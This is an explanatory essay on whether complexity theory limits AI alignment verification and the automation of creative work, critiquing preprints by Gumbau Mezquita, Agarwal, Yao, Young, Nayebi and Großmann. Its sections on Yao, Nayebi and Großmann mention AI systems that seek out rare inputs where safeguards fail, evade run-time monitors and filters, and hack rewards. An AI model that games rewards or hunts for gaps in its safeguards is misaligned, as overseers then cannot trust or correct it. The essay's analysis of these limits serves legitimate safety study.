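A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property. Suppose the property is that an assistant never reveals a customer's address. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A and, if A ever halts, reveals an address. B breaks the rule exactly when A halts, so an algorithm that checked every program for this rule would solve the halting problem. The same proof works for any other non-trivial property if we replace the leak with a behaviour that has the property when a program that does nothing lacks it, or lacks the property when a program that does nothing has it.

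In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that no checker can reach the right verdict on every AI system that is as flexible as a general-purpose computer.

The theorem concerns what a program does, but a checker can still examine the program's code. For example, a developer could send every outgoing message through a filter that deletes customers' addresses. A simple checker can then confirm that no other instruction sends messages. The checker will reject some programs that are safe for other reasons, but the developer can rewrite those.

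Another reply is to build only systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita attributes this idea to Melo and colleagues, who argued in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that this restriction makes alignment decidable. If a system always halts and has finitely many possible inputs, a checker can in principle run it on every input.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A computer can check whether a logical statement holds in any one finite structure, such as a particular table of symbols, but no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it holds in all finite structures. To prove this, one describes a program's run step by step in a table, much as in Stephen Cook's proof about satisfiability. Here the table can be any finite size, and its last row must show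 the program halting. Some finite table fits this description exactly when the program halts, so deciding whether every finite table fails to fit would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to AI by defining a universal safety certificate as one that covers all finite hardware configurations, however large. Real systems run on machines with limited memory. Once engineers set a maximum size, only finitely many configurations remain, so the question is decidable, although checking them all could take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for a single fixed configuration, but adds that checking it can be PSPACE-hard.

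The preprint also covers systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a fixed procedure turns each system into its successor, and turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the procedure changes its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell whether the successor will be safe, even when the original system is known to be safe.

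That inference fails for the preprint's own example, in which a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and the procedure removes its answers to every input except 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem also does not cover procedures that never break the rule, such as installing a new version only after a checker has accepted a proof that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the changes avoids the theorem, but says it also limits self-improvement.

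Finally, Gumbau Mezquita argues that only an equally general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. This assumes that a weaker supervisor can only observe the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. Lean's kernel is far weaker than the models that write proofs for it, yet it can confirm that a claim holds for every input, because it only has to check the proof that the model supplies.

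### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), another single-author preprint, argues that no alignment verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. The paper gives every system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and calls a system aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, for some tolerance δ. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time.

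For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-hardness of network verification if P ≠ NP. For systems that can simulate every program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context length and limited numerical precision cannot simulate every program, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply to them.

Agarwal also gives an argument meant to hold even if P = NP. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it may miss the ones that would expose a misaligned system. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls the system aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tries no input there cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned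 one.

But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so the verifier could read θ. Even a verifier that can only try inputs could tell these two systems apart by trying 0.05. The argument limits outsiders who see only a system's answers, but not a verifier that can analyse the weights.

Agarwal illustrates the trilemma with a 129-parameter network trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both its inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A simple method that calculates bounds without splitting cases could certify 49% of this region, but not 64% or more. This shows a weakness of that method, since verifiers that split cases can handle the much larger ACAS Xu networks.

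The trilemma also permits the address filter, whose checker is sound and fast but rejects some safe programs. Agarwal advises anyone who claims that a system is safe to state which of the three properties they gave up, which inputs the guarantee covers, and what it leaves out. This advice is sensible even if one rejects the second argument.

### Yao's alignment trap

More capable systems can do more damage, so people will tolerate fewer errors from them. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), also a single-author preprint, argues that the acceptable error rate therefore approaches zero just as checking becomes intractable. A policy is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Yao calls a policy perfectly safe if no input leads to harm, and defines its alignment error as the share of inputs that do.

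Deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Yao proves this by building a policy from a logical formula so that the policy causes harm exactly on the assignments that make the formula false. The policy is then safe if and only if the formula is true for every assignment, and deciding whether a formula has that property is coNP-complete.

This part is sound, and Yao extends it to policies that may make a few errors. With m-bit inputs, a single bad input gives an error rate of 2^-m, so any tolerance below 2^-m allows no errors. Yao expects society to require an error rate of one in a billion and claims that this is within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. However, the range shrinks as systems grow. It includes one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and there are only about 540 million 29-bit inputs, so all of them can be tested. For longer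 inputs, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, though only for inputs from the same source as the tests.

Yao also claims that safe networks have zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, so that a random search would never find one. The proof starts from a safe network and changes its weights in the direction that reduces its safety margin. It assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always eliminate the margin, which is false when the margin is wide. For example, a network might take inputs between 0 and 1 and cause harm only when the input exceeds a threshold w. If w is 3, small changes to it leave the network safe, because no input causes harm at any threshold from 2 to 4. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. That standard is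 looser than robust safety, but the result hardly supports a claim of zero volume.

In a further theorem, Yao counts the possible policies and assumes that only one is safe. There are 2^(2^m) ways to assign a yes or no to every m-bit input, so the safe share is 1 in 65,536 for m = 4 and about 1 in 10^308 for m = 10. But if safety required only a particular answer to one dangerous input, half of all policies would be safe.

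Even when only one policy is right, counting the possible policies does not show that training will miss it. There are 2^1024 ways to label every ten-bit number as even or odd, and only one is correct. A simple learning program can find it from a few examples, because the answer depends only on the last bit. Training does not pick policies at random, so whether it finds safe ones depends on the examples, the network and the training method, which the count does not include.

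### Young's result on interpreting instructions

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, a peer-reviewed EACL conference paper, Young (2026) asks whether an AI can check its own understanding of the rules it must follow. In Young's model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints determine which meanings can go together. The problem is to decide whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

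Suppose the rules require an assistant to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. If being helpful means doing what users ask, the assistant needs a record of the conversation, so privacy must mean not sharing data. If honesty means correcting misconceptions, being helpful must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints.

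Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete by turning each variable of a 3-SAT formula into an ambiguous term and each clause into a constraint. The hard part is finding a consistent interpretation. An AI that already has one can check it quickly, because the interpretation is a certificate. A consistent interpretation may still not be what whoever wrote the rules intended.

Young infers that an AI that responds quickly under complex rules cannot have fully verified its interpretation of them. This does not follow for a particular set of rules, because SAT solvers do well on many large formulas, and a company could look for a consistent interpretation once, before releasing the model.

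Young also suggests writing every rule in the form "if A and B, then C", which is easier to check because a program can follow the consequences one by one without searching through combinations. Young conjectures that it is harder to determine whether all consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. In the example, the interpretations disagree about all three terms, and Young would have the assistant ask a person which meaning to use.

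### Nayebi's bound on reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi 2026, peer-reviewed, AAAI) treats alignment as agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with their own beliefs about which states are likely and exchange messages. They agree once their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

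Nayebi proves a lower bound on how much agents must communicate. Once the number of objectives (M) or agents (N) is large enough, no amount of computing power can eliminate this communication, because the agents still have to learn about one another's beliefs. If a million objectives are unrelated and each needs at least one message, the agents must exchange at least a million messages. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode "all human values" is intractable.

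For the number of messages that is always enough, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier preprint, gives the formula

T = O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)),

where D is the number of states in the largest task. Suppose two agents have to agree on one objective, 20 yes-or-no facts describe the task, and ε and δ are both 0.1. Then D is about a million and 1/(ε²δ²) is 10,000, so the total is about 1.06 million messages, up to a constant factor. With 50 facts, it is more than 10^15. With 20 facts but ten agents and ten objectives, it is about 10^14. These are upper limits, and a better method might need fewer messages.

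The dependence on D comes from letting the agents start with different beliefs. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two agents with the same initial beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in this example, however many states the task has.

The formula is also a positive result, because it guarantees that rational agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement. Nayebi gives explicit methods for doing so, and others for agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, which take exponentially longer. The AAAI paper recommends choosing a smaller set of objectives by consensus. It also recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases, because some reward hacking is inevitable in large tasks, where a limited number of samples will miss some rare, harmful states.

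Nayebi's definition requires all the agents to agree on all the objectives. A bank's loan system, however, only has to follow the bank's rules and the law, even if its customers do not agree about everything.

### Worst cases and human institutions

| Result | Status | Only the hardest cases? | Systems designed to be checked | Human institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Established since 1953 | Yes | Not covered | Same limit for any software they use |
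| Trakhtenbrot's theorem, as Gumbau Mezquita applies it | Established theorem, applied in a preprint | Yes | Not covered if memory is limited | Same limit for rules meant to work at any size |
| Agarwal | Preprint | Yes | Not covered if the verifier may reject safe systems | Stricter, since nobody can read an employee's brain |
| Yao | Preprint | Yes, for the verification theorem | Not covered | Same limit for finding every loophole in a law |
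| Young | Peer-reviewed | Yes | Not covered if the rules have a simple form | Same limit for laws with ambiguous terms |
| Nayebi | Peer-reviewed | Shared beliefs make agreement much cheaper | Fewer objectives lower the cost | Same limit, since every agent could be a person |

Yao and Young both defend the focus on worst cases. Yao argues that a capable system with the wrong goals will search for rare situations where its safeguards fail. Young adds that people who try to make models break their rules do the same. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but the hardness theorems concern the systems that are hardest to check, and engineers can choose which system to build. When a verifier proves a rule for a particular ACAS Xu network, the proof covers every input in the stated range, including any that an attacker might find.

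People already live with these limits in other institutions. An employer cannot prove that an accountant will never steal, so it caps the payments the accountant can approve alone and has someone else audit the books. A theorem that applies equally to accountants cannot show that AI systems deserve less trust than people. The case for treating AI differently has to rest on something else, such as the risk that copies of one model will make the same mistake in thousands of companies at once.

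### The strongest current use of these theorems

In the November preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values do not define a single fixed target, that nobody can guarantee in general that a target will be met even once people have fixed one, and that aligned systems can still cause harm together. This argument is broader than the theorems and does not depend on them alone.

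The complexity results support the claim about guarantees. Großmann cites Agarwal and Yao, and a 2026 conference paper in which Bergsträßer and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of one type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. Such problems are as hard as any that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, but argues that a general guarantee must also hold in the difficult cases.

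Developers who give up on verification could monitor a system while it runs or train it to behave well, but Großmann argues that neither provides a guarantee. For sufficiently flexible systems, whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at run time, and no efficient filter can distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, which makes reward hacking possible.

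Großmann's point about scale does not depend on a theorem. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion will fail about every 11.6 days. Failures can also spread when systems copy themselves or interact. In one study that Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues built groups of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a written set of principles. The groups met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

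Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that they need a proof for only one system, with a stated specification and world model, rather than a general method for all systems. Großmann answers, as Andrew Dickson did in 2024, that such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. The hardness theorems do not strengthen this objection, and a faster verification algorithm would not remove it.

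Others reply that approximate alignment is good enough. Großmann agrees that it is for many applications, but warns that rare failures accumulate. How much they matter depends on how much damage each one does and whether anyone can reverse it. A failure every 11.6 days would be tolerable in a system that sorts photographs but not in one that controls a power grid, unless an independent safeguard prevents blackouts.

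Großmann recommends monitoring AI systems' effects after deployment, holding the people who deploy them accountable, and making institutions more resilient, instead of relying on a single certificate. These measures would make sense even if verification were easy, because a certificate for one model does not cover how people use it or how it interacts with other systems.

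## Whether complexity limits the automation of creative work

Researchers have also used complexity theory to argue about whether AI systems can do creative work. These arguments rest on the idea that creating something means searching for an object that passes a check. If that is right, automating creative work is the kind of problem that P versus NP is about.

### Gödel's letter on finding proofs

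On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann a question in a letter that came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says the question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

In *The Gödel Letter*, Gödel (1956) asks how quickly a machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. Trying every text of that length always works but takes far too long. Gödel writes φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine needs on the hardest statement. He thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows only in proportion to n or n². Instead of trying N texts, a machine would then need only about log N or (log N)² steps. For the 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 symbols counted earlier, log₂ N is about 5,600 and its square is about 32 million.

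Gödel wrote that such a machine could completely replace a mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. One would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless. The undecidability of logic does not rule this out, because the machine only looks for proofs up to a fixed length.

Since the problem is NP-complete, φ(n) stays below some polynomial exactly when P = NP. Gödel was therefore far more hopeful about fast proof search than most theorists are today. But his claim was limited to a machine answering questions that someone would still have to ask.

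### Creativity as search

Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, extends the idea from proofs to most of what people try to discover. He argues that people who seriously study a question usually expect to recognise a solution quickly once they have one. An engineer can test whether a new phone meets its specification, and a physicist can test whether a theory fits the data. If someone can turn that recognition into a fast program, the search for a solution is a problem in NP. The question of whether creativity can be automated then becomes the question of whether P equals NP.

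Fitting suitcases into the boot of a car is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any of these searches. With a fast packing algorithm, a mathematician could translate a conjecture and a page limit into a list of suitcase sizes, pack the boot, and translate the arrangement back into a proof. Scott Aaronson wrote in 2006 that if P equalled NP, there would be no special value in "creative leaps", because anyone who could recognise a good solution could also find one.

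Wigderson adds that people doubt that P = NP partly because they recoil from the idea of a mindless robot making discoveries like Einstein's. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger had already called this reasoning "human chauvinistic bravado" in *Opinion 76*, written after a talk Wigderson gave in Madrid, because he expects algorithms to match and eventually surpass human mathematicians. The blog post *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006) shares that expectation but says Zeilberger misread the argument, which is that creating something good seems to take much more effort than appreciating it, for people and algorithms alike. On this reading, P ≠ NP would make some creative work hard for both and would not reserve any of it for people.

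### When nobody can write down the check

Wigderson's thesis works best for mathematics. He guessed that a fully formal version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might fill 20,000 pages, and that a simple program could check it in a second. Claude's formal version is far longer, but checking it at the speed at which nanoda checked the Riemann proof would still take only a little over 20 minutes, whereas Wiles spent years finding the argument.

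Wigderson's main example from science is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It produces far more data than anyone can store, and physicists learn something new from fewer than one collision in a million. Programs therefore select within moments which collisions to keep. Wigderson calls them an efficient recognition device for new knowledge. But they can only apply criteria that physicists thought of beforehand, so they might discard evidence of something nobody expected.

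Wigderson admits that his argument is less secure for the arts. He speculates that we enjoy a piano sonata because it satisfies some efficient, highly individual evaluation process. Even if he is right, a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would need a written specification of that process, which the listener can't provide.

A computer that has only the listener's verdicts must play its candidates one by one. There are 12^8, or about 430 million, eight-note melodies that use the twelve notes in an octave. Playing them all at five seconds each would take 68 years. If the listener wanted one particular melody and gave no hint when a candidate came close, the search would be no shorter even if P = NP. Real listeners do give hints, and a model trained on their ratings could check candidates in their place, but the search might then find melodies that the model rates highly and listeners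 don't like.

A research agenda is harder still to judge. Its value may depend on what other people do with the results over twenty years, and experts who agree about the results may disagree about whether they were worth having. A proof that P equals NP, or that it does not, would not show how hard it is to automate such work well.

### Whether a machine can learn to behave like a person

If thinking is a kind of computation, a computer may be able to think as people do in principle but take too long to do so in practice. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this difference matters to philosophy, including debates about whether machines can think.

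van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, rely on the same difference. They grant that human cognition is computation, but claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable. Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

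The standard she has to meet is very low. Suppose that in each situation there are 1,000 possible actions and people might take any of 10 of them, so that a random choice is right 1% of the time. Her program only has to beat chance by at least 1/n^d for some fixed d, where n is the length of the description of a situation. With n = 100 and d = 2, a program that was right 1.01% of the time would be enough, and her method would only have to produce such a program once in 10,000 attempts.

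The theorem states that this task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is intractable. The proof starts from a problem in which a computer sees strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. It knows in advance that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or
- no program of that size predicts labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

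Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem, because anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did noticeably better than a coin toss, the first case would hold. If the method kept failing after many attempts, the second almost certainly would. The conclusion that AI-by-Learning is intractable therefore also depends on the unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, including ones that make random choices.

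Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They also apply this conclusion to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building those abilities one at a time would not help, because a fast way of combining them would give a fast solution to the whole problem.

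Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to labelled strings that have nothing to do with people. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on those strings. The proof works only if D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. In that case the theorem shows that no fast method learns every pattern that a fast program could produce, which theorists already believed. For example, labels computed by a cryptographic hash function are easy to produce but hard to learn.

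Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, although neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would even apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint. The mistake resembles calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. That formula may have only two entries in each clause, and a fast algorithm exists for formulas of that kind.

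Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of the distribution of human behaviour and an argument that this distribution is hard to learn. One might look for hard cases in human behaviour, since people can carry out algorithms by hand, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this. Learning may become much easier if the data include their written steps. Without those steps, a failure to learn may not be interesting, because nobody expects a machine to predict a message encrypted with a secret one-time pad.

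Children are also evidence against the broader reading of the theorem. They learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, from far less than perfect data. Evolution gave their brains built-in structure, but Dr. Ingenia may also use methods with built-in structure. Engineers might never find a method as well suited to human behaviour as a child's brain. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved it impossible.

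### What a language model can compute

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the number of operations a language model performs, which they estimate at about N² × d for a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. They measured a small Llama model on 17-token prompts. It performed 109,243,372,873 operations each time, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

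According to their theorem, a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of length N contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than N. They rely on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. They also conclude that one AI agent cannot, in general, check another's work on such tasks. Their example is an agent that has to confirm by brute force that a round trip through 20 cities is the shortest.

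The theorem fails for one of the paper's own examples, multiplying two n × n matrices. The usual method takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt that lists both matrices contains 2n² numbers, so its length N is at least 2n². N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The model may still get the product wrong, but not because it performs too few operations.

The claim about checking assumes that checking a result takes at least as much work as producing it. The random test for matrix products described earlier is a counterexample, since it takes far less work than multiplying the matrices by the usual method. Proving that a route is the shortest is much harder, but it is also hard for people and ordinary programs.

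The more general problem is that Sikka and Sikka count the operations behind a single step, while a model can take many steps. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps the cups 100 times and asks where the ball is. A model that answers at once must combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to track one swap at a time. Writing out steps like this is called chain of thought, and the written tokens serve as the model's memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested models on a similar task. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers.

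In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show how the number of steps a transformer, the standard design for language models, writes out limits what it can compute. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the two extremes in the table.

| Written steps for an input of size n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | In essentially all known results, only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
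| About log n | Still not, under standard assumptions, whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
| About n | At most what a computer can do in roughly n² steps, with memory proportional to n |
| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

These results concern idealised transformers. They show that suitable weights exist, which does not mean that training will find them.

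Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer, escape the limit. They say each step is still as limited as before, and that models are allowed far too few tokens for many tasks. The first point does not rule out an escape because, as the table shows, many limited steps can add up to any computation in P. The second is a real constraint, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be impractical.

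Sikka and Sikka also cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so writing them all out takes a long time. But a model can write a short program that prints them and have a computer run it. Sikka and Sikka say the theorem covers AI agents, yet an agent that can run programs can do far more computing than the model does itself. They accept that composite systems, including several models working together, can do more than a single model. Their argument is strongest for a model that must answer immediately and without tools.

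### Why the same limits apply to people

Mathematicians also search for proofs, and they have no known way around NP-completeness. Wigderson argues that all the evidence points to the brain being an efficient computational device, like every other natural process. Any problem a brain has solved was therefore one that an efficient computation could solve. (Strictly speaking, a single problem can't be hard in the sense of P versus NP, because a program could simply store its answer. The classes describe families of problems that keep getting larger.)

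He distinguishes the occasional successes that we call creative from "complete, universal creativity", the ability to solve every task whose solutions are easy to recognise. If P ≠ NP, no person or machine has the universal kind. People have only ever had occasional successes, and P ≠ NP does not rule these out for machines.

An argument that complexity stops machines but not people would have to show that the brain does something a computer can't efficiently imitate. Wigderson mentions thinkers who have proposed such theories, but he sees no evidence for them, and he says that allowing for quantum computers would not change his argument. Van Rooij and colleagues can't claim that the brain does something beyond computation, since they grant that cognition is computation. They argue instead that a human-like program would be hard to find, even if it were easy to run.

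### Open problems that AI solved in 2026, and ones it did not

In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by an internal version of its model Astra. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement on his blog, thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Among the results were:

- the existence of non-sofic groups, which are algebraic structures that finite rearrangements cannot approximate,
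- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are uniquely determined by an associated algebra,
- new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions,
- a proof that the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target, is hard even to approximate within certain factors, and
- a lower bound of about n^4/log n on formulas for the permanent, which the larger bounds claimed in November would supersede.

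OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem, at the prices of an existing model. People then used Astra to turn the arguments into papers, and Astra wrote a Lean version of each.

The figure excludes the cost of developing Astra and of the attempts that failed. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, including some or all of the Millennium Prize problems, though it had not spent much on any one problem. OpenAI did not say how many it had tried. If it had spent $200 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, each solution would have cost $2,000 once the failures were included. That would still be cheap for results that the mathematician Daniel Litt called "a big deal".

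The failures in August were a poor guide to later results. Within four months, AI systems had produced formal proofs concerning two Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz also reports that two models already available to the public proved the existence of non-sofic groups once people asked them to. He concludes that the main obstacle had often been asking the right question. However, people who asked after the announcement had an advantage over the first people to try the problem, because they knew a model could solve it.

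A fixed list of problems gives a better idea of how often AI fails than an announcement of successes. The problems OpenAI reported solving included three of the hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a set of Erdős problems in September 2026, and most of them stayed unsolved. An unsolved problem might have only very long proofs, or a short proof that no system has found, so the failures don't show that complexity sets a limit. The successes don't show that P = NP either, because that would require a fast method for every statement. They also don't refute van Rooij and colleagues, whose claim is about behaving like a person rather than solving hard problems.

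### What would be left for people

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis. After two AI companies claimed to have refuted it, Impagliazzo worried that people might be left mainly to verify what AI discovers. Paturi replied that human creativity remains central to guiding research, according to The News International. The researchers also warned that a few technology companies could monopolize research tools.

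In mathematics, people may lose even the job of verifying, since Lean now does much of it. Alexander Gerko, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there are already too few mathematicians to process AI-assisted results, and predicts fifty years of mathematical progress in two years.

Paturi's view fits the August results, since people had posed the problems Astra solved and thought them important. But it describes how people and models divided the work in 2026, and no theorem implies that this division must last. Testing whether a model can choose good problems would take much longer than checking a proof, because mathematicians may need decades to find out which questions were worth asking.
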